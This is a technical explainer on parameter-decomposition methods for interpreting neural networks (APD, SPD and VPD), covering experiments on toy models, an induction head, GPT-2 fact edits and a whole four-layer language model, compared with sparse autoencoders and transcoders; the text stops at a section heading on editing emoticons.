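Braun and colleagues applied APD to the MLP's 100,000 weights. They started with 130 components because they expected some to die. For each of the 100 inputs, APD learned a component that computed that input's function, mostly with the same neurons as the original network.

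To check that the components were separate, the team repeatedly turned off a random half of them. The error rose only slightly if the components for the inputs that were present stayed on, but rose a lot if they were turned off. Even when they stayed on, the errors fell into two groups, because some components also helped process a second input. Turning off such a component caused a larger error whenever its second input was present.

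The fixed number of active components caused part of this trouble. One input was present at a time on average, and the team let APD use an average of 1.28 components. The extra 0.28 meant that a batch almost never had more inputs than components to process them. But APD also used the spare components, splitting the computation for some inputs across several components. With an average of exactly 1, APD split fewer inputs this way, but more components learned to handle two inputs completely.

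A third network spread the same task over two layers with 25 neurons each. Starting from 200 components, APD again learned components for individual inputs, which included neurons from both layers. The errors were similar to those in the one-layer network, but more components handled two inputs.

Both problems almost disappeared in the two-layer network when the team limited each component to rank one in each layer. A rank-one component can't fully compute two of these functions. This constraint suits a task where every mechanism is known to have rank one, but it would prevent APD from finding a mechanism that needs several dimensions.

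Filan objected on AXRP that these tests were more about representing inputs than about mechanisms, since each mechanism corresponded to exactly one input feature. Sharkey shared the concern and proposed adding a fixed rotation to the middle of the toy model of superposition. The network would use the whole rotation on every input, so APD should find one component for it, in addition to the components for the individual features.

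One test in the paper's appendix goes further in this direction. The team hand-built a two-layer network that added up four wave-shaped functions of a number, each with its own on–off switch and ten neurons. APD roughly separated the four functions but put some weights in the wrong component, and small changes to the settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues say they picked the example they show from many runs.

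### Does the network compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues weren't sure that their network computed in superposition, which should only work when inputs are sparse, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead. Heimersheim then studied the one-layer network with three researchers from outside Apollo, and they first presented their results at a workshop in 2025. Their paper, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026), traced the network's low error to an unintended feature of its design.

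The random matrix that places the inputs in the residual stream gives them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. When the network converts the stream back into outputs, a little of each input leaks into every other output, typically about 3%. The MLP can reduce the error by correcting this leakage, so its real target is

ReLU(**x**) + *M***x**

where *M* is a matrix of small random numbers that describes the corrections. One would expect this to make the task harder, but it makes sharing neurons worthwhile.

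A case with two inputs and one neuron shows how this can happen. Only one input is nonzero at a time, and its value is 1 or −1. The neuron can serve the first input alone, or it can add the two inputs together and write equally to both outputs. The table gives the total error over the four possible inputs:

| Task and loss | Neuron serves one input | Neuron serves both |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing, squared error | 1 | 1 |
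| Mixing of 0.25, squared error | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| No mixing, fourth power of the error | 1 | 0.25 |

Without mixing, sharing the neuron has no advantage under squared error, because it replaces one error of 1 with four errors of 0.5, whose squares also add up to 1. With mixing, the correct outputs for the two inputs are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). These are more alike, so one neuron can approximate both.

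Bhagat and colleagues found the same dependence in the full network. The obvious solution ignores half the inputs. An ignored input adds no loss when it is negative and *x*² when it is positive, which averages to 1/6. The average loss over all 100 inputs is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The original network's loss was about 0.06. When they removed the mixing, trained networks no longer got below 0.083 on sparse inputs. As they increased the typical size of the entries in *M* from zero to about 0.03, the loss fell steadily.

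Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. They also found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions in which *M* was largest, though they could not fully explain how the network worked.

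This weakens the evidence from Braun and colleagues' second and third experiments. In the second, APD still split a network with shared neurons into components that one could mostly remove independently. But Braun and colleagues judged success by whether APD found 100 separate ReLU mechanisms, which the network may not contain. Part of what the network learned was a correction that involves all the inputs at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show that APD can recover mechanisms from a network that computes in superposition. The same doubt applies to the two-layer network in the third experiment, which has the same kind of random matrix, although Bhagat and colleagues didn't study that network. The toy model of superposition is unaffected, but it tests storage more than computation.

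A later version of the network could provide the missing test. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. This loss penalizes one large error more than several small ones, as the last row of the table shows. The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the obvious solution's loss was about 28 times as high as the network's.

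Each input in this network activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the values of one input's neurons to the neurons of another input with a set of the same size, the second input's output was always the largest. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), an outside paper on such codes, also treats this network as a real case of computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and its successor on it.

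### Where the method breaks down

APD takes too much memory and computation to use on large networks. Each component can take about as much memory as the original network, so 130 components for the compressed-computation network, which has 100,000 weights, needed roughly 13 million numbers. In the worst case, the number of components grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the memory grows with its square. For Conjecture's 31-million-parameter language model, that would be about 10¹⁵ numbers. The attributions also require a separate backward pass for every output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary.

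Braun and colleagues thought the method could be made to use far fewer computing resources. Theory suggests that if a network has many mechanisms, most of them must be low-rank, and so take much less memory to store. Apollo Research suggested first finding rank-one pieces and then grouping those that are active together. Braun and colleagues also noted that decomposing a whole network with autoencoders might take as many resources or more, since every layer needs its own dictionary and nobody knows how large it should be.

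A more serious problem is that the team needed to know the right answer to find good settings. The results depended strongly on the weights of the three losses and less strongly on the number of active components. Sharkey said on AXRP that the team chose this number by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms. Conjecture had similarly relied on known features in 2022, and then couldn't identify good settings for a language model. The experiments show that APD can represent the right decomposition and sometimes reach it, but not that someone who didn't know the answer would recognise it.

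The simplicity loss also favours mechanisms that stay in one layer. It sums ranks over all the weight matrices, so a computation spread over two layers can incur twice the penalty of an equivalent one in a single layer. This works against the aim of finding mechanisms wherever they are, and the team hoped to find a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on layers.

Finally, gradients can give a poor estimate of a component's importance. Suppose an attention head assigns scores of 10 and 0 to two positions. The first position gets 99.995% of the attention, and a small change to its score makes almost no difference. The gradient therefore predicts that reducing the score from 10 to 0 would lower this share by less than 0.05 percentage points. In fact, the share would fall to 50%, because the two scores would be equal. An error like this could cause APD to leave out a component that the network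 depends on.

None of the toy networks had attention, so the experiments didn't test this case. In earlier versions, mostly on the hand-built network, the team removed components one by one instead of using gradients and noticed little difference. A commenter on the announcement reported that the two methods also gave almost identical results in other networks. Apollo Research still made replacing the gradients its first priority. It planned to train the components and, at the same time, learn how far each one can be removed on each input.

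## Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

In June 2025, five months after the APD paper, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), at Goodfire. Like APD, SPD splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, using as few parts as possible on any input. It drops three things that made APD impractical: components as large as the whole network, a fixed number of active components, and gradients as the measure of importance. In its announcement, Goodfire gave the example that knowing a model has a "Paris feature" is less useful than knowing how the model builds it from simpler parts.

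### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents, which are matrices of rank one. Each is the product of two vectors, **u** and **v**:

*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + … + **u**_C**v**_Cᵀ

For an activation **a**, a subcomponent computes the dot product **v** · **a** and adds that multiple of **u** to the matrix's output, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but SPD's directions don't have to be perpendicular, so the number of subcomponents, *C*, can exceed the number of rows or columns.

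Extra subcomponents help when a network uses one matrix for many separate jobs. For example, an MLP might recognise more two-word phrases than the residual stream has dimensions. When a reader asked in a discussion of the paper what SPD should find in that case, Bushnaq and colleagues said they tentatively expected one subcomponent per phrase in the MLP's first matrix. One objection was that SPD could never find more subcomponents than the larger of a matrix's two dimensions. They replied that it could, and had done so in a preliminary test on a tiny language model, but conceded that none of the paper's toy networks showed this.

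Rank-one pieces also save a lot of memory. APD needed 13 million numbers for the compressed-computation network, which has two 50-by-1,000 matrices. An SPD subcomponent takes only 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 numbers, so 100 subcomponents for each matrix take 210,000, about a sixtieth of APD's total. The saving grows with the size of the network. In Conjecture's 31-million-parameter language model, an APD component would take 31 million numbers, while a subcomponent of one MLP matrix would take 256 + 1,024 = 1,280.

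### Causal importance and random masks

SPD also has to determine which subcomponents the network needs on each input. It trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance *g*, a number from 0 to 1. A training step has five parts:

1. Run the original network on an input, and record its output and the activation that enters each matrix.
2. Give each subcomponent's small network the dot product **v** · **a**, and get back a value of *g*.
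3. Draw a random number *r* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and calculate its mask, *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*.
4. Multiply each subcomponent by its mask, add the results up, and run the network with these masked matrices.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the small networks to reduce four losses.

The mask is always between *g* and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the output has to stay the same whether the subcomponent is fully on, partly on or off.

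| Loss | Formula | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | (1/*N*) Σ (*W*ᵢⱼ − Σ_c *u*_c,ᵢ *v*_c,ⱼ)² | The subcomponents add up to the original *N* weights |
| Stochastic reconstruction | *D*(masked output, original output) | The output survives masking in all matrices at once |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same, averaged over runs that mask one matrix each | The same, with a less noisy training signal |
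| Importance minimality | Σ *g*ᵖ over all subcomponents | The network needs few subcomponents on each input |

Here *D* is the KL divergence for language models and the squared error for the toy networks. Without the last loss, the small networks that compute the importances could satisfy the other losses by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. The last loss pushes each *g* down until a lower value would harm the output. SPD doesn't need APD's simplicity loss, because each subcomponent already has rank one and lies within a single matrix.

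SPD largely avoids the shrinkage seen in APD's components and in sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty, because it penalises the importances instead of the weights. If an important subcomponent gets a *g* of 0.95 instead of 1, its mask varies between 0.95 and 1, but its weights can keep their full size.

This also allows a squared penalty (*p* = 2), which wouldn't make an autoencoder sparse because the autoencoder could replace one coefficient of 1 with two of 0.5 and halve the sum of squares. In SPD, splitting a necessary subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each has an importance of about 1.

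Bushnaq and colleagues originally used random masks only to check their decompositions. They credit Heimersheim with the idea of training on an early version of this test.

### Why one has to test every combination

Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions. Subcomponent A adds 5 to the first position's score, and subcomponent B adds 5 to the second's. The roles of A and B are interchangeable, and the division of attention depends only on the difference between the two scores:

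| Subcomponents kept | Scores | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5, 5 | 50% |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 50% |
| Only A | 5, 0 | 99.3% |
| Only B | 0, 5 | 0.7% |

If we only ever removed both at once, we would conclude that the head needs neither. SPD draws a separate mask for each, so the two scores usually differ unless both subcomponents have an importance of 1. Removing one subcomponent at a time isn't enough either, because a network that has two copies of a part and needs only one can lose either copy but not both.

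Random masks also prevent a form of cheating that resembles feature splitting. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, a 2025 explanation of SPD, illustrates this cheating with a matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged. The intended decomposition has two subcomponents, and most inputs need both. The alternative has many subcomponents that read and write along different directions, and only the one closest to the input counts as important. This gives roughly the right output with one active subcomponent instead of two. Filler subcomponents that never count as important make all the subcomponents sum to the original weights.

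For example, four such subcomponents at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees together double every vector, so the filler has to subtract one copy of it. On the input (1, 0), the first subcomponent alone gives the correct answer. But if the masks remove only the filler, the output is (2, 0), and if they keep the filler and the first subcomponent but remove the other three, it is (0, 0). The cheating decomposition therefore has a high reconstruction loss.

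Random masks may still miss rare harmful combinations, especially when there are many subcomponents. Goodfire later added masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

### Results on the toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues first repeated APD's test on the toy model of superposition. The table compares the columns of the original matrix with the closest learned parts, using mean max cosine similarity for direction and the average ratio of their lengths for size:

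| Network | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 89% | 1.000, 99% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 94% | 1.000, 101% |
| 5 in 2, with a hidden identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 99% |
| 40 in 10, with a hidden identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 103% |

In the smallest network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five learned the five columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The result was the same with different random seeds.

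The last two networks have an extra matrix in the middle that leaves the hidden activation unchanged. This is close to the test Sharkey proposed on AXRP, in which the network uses one mechanism on every input. It also tests the earlier claim that parameter methods don't split a linear map into ever finer pieces. With two hidden dimensions, SPD split the extra matrix into exactly two subcomponents, even though five features pass through it.

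SPD decomposed the compressed-computation network differently from APD. It split the MLP's first matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, but split the second into 50 that tended to be active together whatever the input. The second matrix has rank 50, so Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the network uses it as a single part. APD had split that matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per input, which they now blamed on a poor choice for the number of active components.

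One reader thought this result revealed little, because the 100 inputs have linearly independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so one can always split the first matrix into 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to a single input. The reader thought the interesting matrix was the second, which SPD had left whole. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that leaving it whole was correct. They argued that writing the result of each small computation back separately would add a lot of noise, so a network often does best to apply one linear map to everything. They had assumed otherwise in earlier theoretical work, until the researcher Linda Linsefors corrected them. They also agreed that the network was a weaker test than they had hoped, since it probably doesn't compute in superposition.

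SPD also worked when the same task was spread over two or three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two. SPD found subcomponents for each input in every layer's first matrix, and the second matrices again behaved as one large part, now spread across the layers. But these results depended on the random seed, and the team didn't understand why the learned weights in the two-layer network were systematically a little too strong.

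SPD is still sensitive to the strength of its importance penalty. Several subcomponents responded to each input when the penalty was too weak, and when it was too strong, the importances fell well below 1, the outputs became inaccurate, and the second matrix split into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD much less sensitive to this setting than APD was to its number of active components, which one would have to guess for a real network.

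They also suggested checks that don't require knowing all the true mechanisms. Some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, and the masked network should perform almost as well as the original. Researchers could insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it.

### An induction head and two facts in GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) reported the first published tests of SPD on transformers. Logan Riggs Smith had replicated Conjecture's autoencoder experiment two years earlier. He and Casper Christensen first had to change how SPD predicts importance. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what comes after "manager". A small network that processes one position at a time might not distinguish the two, so they added a simple attention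 step that uses information from other positions.

They tested this on an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Their transformer had two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained a special marker twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. This takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker. In the second, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

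SPD found this circuit. Each attention head has a query and a key matrix, which determine where it attends, and a value matrix, which determines what information it moves. SPD found one subcomponent in each of these matrices except the second layer's value matrix, where it found 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith thought this matrix needed more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The reconstructed attention pattern closely matched the original in the second layer but differed noticeably in the first, perhaps because training only used the prediction at the final position.

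For GPT-2 small, Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can build a new shortcut in weights that the model doesn't need for these sentences. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could simply write the name of the sport. They therefore added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced at a time, so that a shortcut can't depend on the rest of the decomposition.

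They found 96 active subcomponents in total. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Removing these directions from the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on other facts. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods".

Christensen and Smith suggested that the first MLP might store these facts. The experiment shows that the subcomponents have a specific effect, but a subcomponent that only helps the model recognise a name could have the same effect. The authors showed that one can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. Two sentences are also too few to show whether SPD can find a language model's mechanisms in general.

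### Grouping subcomponents across layers

The induction head uses several matrices in two layers, but each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents to describe the whole mechanism. In the toy networks, they could do this by eye because they knew the correct grouping.

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) automates this step by calculating how strongly the importances of each pair of subcomponents correlate across inputs. It treats these correlations as links in a graph and looks for groups of strongly linked subcomponents. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models. In small language models, some groups seemed to track important people or things in a text, and others verb tense. The paper offers these as hypotheses for causal tests, which is appropriate because mechanisms active on the same inputs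 can still do different things.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues instead returned to the description-length formula behind APD, under which merging pieces shortens the description if they are active together often enough. Their method starts with every subcomponent in its own group, merges pairs of groups step by step, and keeps the grouping at which further merging would no longer shorten the description.

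This method compares importances only at the same position in the text, which is a problem for induction heads. In Christensen and Smith's transformer, the second layer's query subcomponent was active at the final marker and its key subcomponent at the token to copy. The two always work together but are never active at the same position, so the method would not group them.

Because SPD groups subcomponents after training, it may also test them too strictly. In the earlier attention example, A and B each had to count as important because removing just one changed the output. If they formed a single component, one mask would weaken both equally, attention would stay at 50%, and the component would count as unimportant.

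It isn't yet clear how best to measure which subcomponents belong together. Goodfire hosts a benchmark that compares several measures on toy networks with one to three layers. One measure uses Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a network's output is to small changes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, it scored 0.26 lower than a control that took the parameters into account and barely beat a baseline that ignored directions.

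### How far features are directions again

APD allowed a mechanism to have any rank, partly so that it could act on multidimensional features. SPD's subcomponents look much more like the features of 2022. Each reads from one direction, and in the original version its importance depends only on the activation along that direction, much like the coefficient of a sparse autoencoder's hidden unit. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* compares the directions that subcomponents write to with an autoencoder's dictionary.

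But SPD doesn't assume that each of these directions is a feature. Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, and computes "three hours later" by rotating it 45 degrees. SPD needs two subcomponents for this. One could read the horizontal part of the hand's position and write it along (0.71, 0.71), and the other could read the vertical part and write it along (−0.71, 0.71). Neither subcomponent means anything by itself, and other pairs would work equally well, because only their sum, the rotation, is the mechanism. The two subcomponents of the hidden identity matrix are arbitrary in the same way.

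SPD therefore treats directions as building blocks, which can be grouped to represent features with several dimensions. This works in principle, because however SPD splits a rotation, the pieces add up to the same matrix. The evidence from language models is less encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their later version of the method with different random seeds, the average similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match in another run was only 0.28. If the runs had found the same mechanisms and split them differently, grouping the subcomponents should have raised the similarity substantially, but it rose only to 0.32. They hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so a better grouping method might raise it further.

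Grouping also can't help when one subcomponent contains two mechanisms. If two rank-one subcomponents write to the same direction **u**, their sum is **u**(**v**₁ + **v**₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. If no input requires both, the merged subcomponent is active exactly when either of the originals would be, so keeping them separate doesn't lower the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in language models, where some subcomponents seemed to perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether **v** · **a** was strongly positive or strongly negative. In response, they added a penalty on subcomponents that are active too often.

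## Parameter decomposition of a whole language model

By early 2026, researchers had tested parameter decomposition on toy networks, tiny transformers and GPT-2 small's processing of two sentences. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first decomposition of everything a language model does with ordinary text. They called the method adversarial parameter decomposition and abbreviated it VPD because APD already referred to the 2025 method. Like SPD, VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and learns each one's causal importance on every input. It adds harsher masks and a penalty for using the same subcomponent too often.

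For the test, the team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The team decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not the matrix that converts tokens into vectors and back.

### The lookup-table argument

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for strict masks with a decomposition that is obviously worthless. For each text in the training data, we invent a component that gives the model's original output on that text, and we count it as important only there. We then add one last component, important nowhere, so that the components sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every output on the training data exactly and needs only one component per text. But it is a lookup table that we could build without looking inside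 the model, and it would be useless on new text.

The table passes a test that keeps only the important component, but it fails if we also keep some of the others, because the component for one text can distort the output on another. We can therefore rule the table out by requiring the output to stay the same for every combination of unimportant components we keep.

The same requirement allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains how the model closes a bracket in one text, and another explains how it chooses a pronoun in a second text. If unimportant components are harmless in any combination, a model made from both sets will give the right output on both texts. Researchers could keep adding texts until they had an explanation of the whole model. Two entries of the lookup table, by contrast, would interfere with each other if combined.

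### Masks that do the most damage

SPD tests combinations of mask values by drawing masks at random, but with thousands of subcomponents, random draws almost never produce an extreme combination. If the output changes only when ten particular masks are all below 0.1, and each mask is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, that happens about once in ten billion draws. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, they could find permitted masks that made its output worse than random.

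VPD looks for such masks during training:

1. Give every subcomponent a mask between its causal importance and 1.
2. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
3. Use gradients to move every mask in the direction that increases the divergence, without leaving the permitted range.
4. After a few rounds, adjust the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the divergence.

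To save computing power, the search makes only three moves per training step and continues from its previous settings on the next batch of text. Training also keeps SPD's random masks, mainly because it can stall early without them.

An unlimited search for damaging masks would be too strict a test. Suppose an input leaves 10,000 small circuits unused, and each contributes noise of either +0.001 or −0.001 to the same output. The contributions mostly cancel, to a total of about 0.1. Masks that removed only the negative contributions would raise the total to about 5, so even a correct decomposition would fail. To evaluate a decomposition, the team therefore searches for one set of masks that does damage across a whole batch of texts. Because noise differs from text to text, a shared set of masks can't easily amplify it, but can still reveal a systematic fault.

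### A penalty on frequent use

The second addition addresses subcomponents that merge two unrelated mechanisms. Let *s* be a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text. SPD's penalty is proportional to *s*, while VPD's is proportional to

*s* + ½ *s* log₂(1 + *s*)

Both methods first raise each importance to a power, which makes no difference if all importances are 0 or 1. Suppose a merged subcomponent is important at eight positions, four for each mechanism. Its penalty is 8 + ½ × 8 × 3.17, or 20.7. If VPD separates the two mechanisms, each subcomponent has a penalty of 4 + ½ × 4 × 2.32, and the total is 17.3. Under SPD's penalty, the total would be 8 either way. Splitting a single mechanism in half would still raise the penalty, as it does in SPD.

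Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mostly by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice, but they also offer a justification based on description length. A small error in a subcomponent does harm every time the model uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent needs a more precise description, with more bits.

VPD also handles the sum of the subcomponents differently. For each matrix, it puts any difference between this sum and the original weights into an extra component whose importance is always zero. The masks can therefore remove this component at any time, and another penalty keeps it small.

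VPD predicts the importances with one eight-layer transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices, whereas SPD's original version used a very small network for each subcomponent. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model.

### Ten thousand live subcomponents

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 were important at any one position in a text, or 2.1% of those in use. The subcomponents in use were spread unevenly across layers, with 3,709 in the first and 848 in the second.

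The team measured how well the decomposed model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss. It also reported how much of the original model's training would have been enough to reach the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
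| All, with the importances as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second column of numbers falls much faster than the loss rises because a model improves very slowly late in training. The fourth row matters most to anyone who hopes to explain the model through its roughly 205 important subcomponents. These alone predict text about as well as the model did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have improved this figure by training for it directly, but that this would have rewarded the kind of cheating seen in the lookup table.

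They compare these figures with the roughly 10% for OpenAI's sparse autoencoder in GPT-4. The comparison favours VPD, which replaces all the matrices in all four layers, while the autoencoder replaced a single layer. It is also rough, since the two models differ enormously in size and may not have been trained with equal compute efficiency.

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. In the second layer, one is active on "and", "or" and "but", another on newlines, and another on titles and introductions, particularly those of scientific papers. To test this, the team gave a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder elements with the usual training, and better than transcoder elements trained on the model's output. They reached these scores only after the team ignored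 importances below 0.1, which were mostly noise.

### Whether VPD splits features

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD splits features, as dictionaries of activations do, by running it with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is lower than the earlier figure of 10,000 because it counts only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly the same. By contrast, when the team enlarged transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 elements, nearly all the new elements came into use.

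The team then looked for elements in a small dictionary that had several close matches in a larger one, counting two elements as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions was above 0.5. They found several matches for 57% of the elements in the small transcoders, but for only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against feature splitting than it looks, because VPD subcomponents often have no close match in another run. Between runs that differed only in random seed, the average similarity of the closest output directions was 0.48. The constant number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD doesn't split features.

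The team also found why SPD had split a matrix into too many pieces when the importance penalty was too strong. A flaw in SPD's formula let masks fall slightly below zero, and correcting it largely stopped the splitting.

### Attention spread over several heads

Attention patterns that span several heads had been a problem for sparse autoencoders. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all six heads in a layer together, and a subcomponent can have weights in every head.

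These subcomponents also break down the attention scores. The score that a head gives to an earlier position is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Since both matrices are sums of rank-one pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (**v**_Q · **a**) (**u**_Q · *R***u**_K) (**v**_K · **b**)

Here **a** is the activation at the current position, **b** is the activation at the earlier one, and *R* is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so we can see which pairs favour nearby or distant tokens without running the model. The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

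One of these pairs makes the model attend to recent tokens. Its query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. The pair contributes most at short distances in several heads, not only in the one researchers would normally label the "previous token head". Having weights in many heads is only weak evidence that a subcomponent has the same function in all of them, but Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the query subcomponent. Attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents had no noticeable effect.

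The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and newlines and is important on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at a different range in each head. A third example is mostly confined to two heads. Its query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and is usually important only when the text contains a word such as "it" or "there" that the verb can attend to. This detector is rather crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

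The team knows less about what information the heads move. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read from mostly different parts of the residual stream, so together they may move more information than one head could, but the team calls this evidence weak.

### A lead over transcoders that depends on training

The team also trained transcoders, including cross-layer ones, for the same language model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. At every level of sparsity, VPD raised the model's loss less than the transcoders did, whether the team measured sparsity by the active elements in each matrix, the active elements in each MLP, or the number of parameters in the active elements.

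This comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's output, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the output as well, and VPD's clear lead disappeared. How well the transcoders did now depended on the inputs they received. In one setting, every transcoder reads the original model's activations. In another, it reads activations that already contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. In the third, the team replaces only one MLP at a time. The table shows the rise in loss:

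| Method and training | Tested in the same setting | Tested in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders, activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the setting they were made for but did much worse in the others. Those trained on activations with errors seem to have learned to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original MLPs don't do. VPD did about equally well in all three settings, partly because the random and adversarial masks used in its training expose it to many kinds of partial replacement, including ones like those in the three settings.

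Transcoders with the usual training still have one advantage over VPD, which is that their elements are more similar between runs with different random seeds. The average similarity of the closest elements was 0.81 for transcoders, 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders, and about 0.5 for VPD. The VPD figure was about the same whether the team compared the directions that subcomponents read from or those they write to.

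### "The princess lost her crown"

Bushnaq and colleagues next tried to trace how the model produces a single word. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are important somewhere in this text, but many help to predict other words, so the team calculated new importances that kept only the subcomponents needed for "her".

It did this in two ways. The first removed everything that seemed unimportant and checked whether the remaining subcomponents still predicted "her". This left only six, which form two easily understood paths:

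- Four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female. Two in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last layer's attention block move the information to the position of "lost".
- Two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

The second way also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents. The table shows the probability of "her" for both sets:

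| Subcomponents counted as important | All others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The first column of probabilities shows that the six subcomponents alone predict "her" with more confidence than the original model does, but they aren't the whole mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six can produce "her" but can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, and in this test those parts have been removed. Random masks don't reveal the problem either. When the team used them to select subcomponents, it got a set of 14 that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

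A second example gives evidence that doesn't depend on adversarial masks, which could be criticized as an artificial test because nobody would normally run a model with them. The model correctly predicts the closing bracket in "<u,v>" with a probability of 0.547. When the team removed the relevant output subcomponents of the second layer's attention block from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015, so the model needs them. But when the team removed the same subcomponents from a version that contained only the important subcomponents, the probability stayed close to 1, so testing only that version would have missed their role.

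The team thinks this problem affects much of circuits research, because many methods look for a small part of a network that can do a task alone. Such a part can still be informative. The six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". For "The prince lost his crown", the team found another set of six, which seem less tied to gender. When the team ran the princess sentence with this second set, the model predicted "his", which suggests that "his" is the model's default.

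The larger sets are harder to understand. The set for the prince contains 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the set for the princess. The team explained only the strongest paths in each set. Adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443, so even the 150 subcomponents don't account for the whole prediction.

### Editing emoticons by hand

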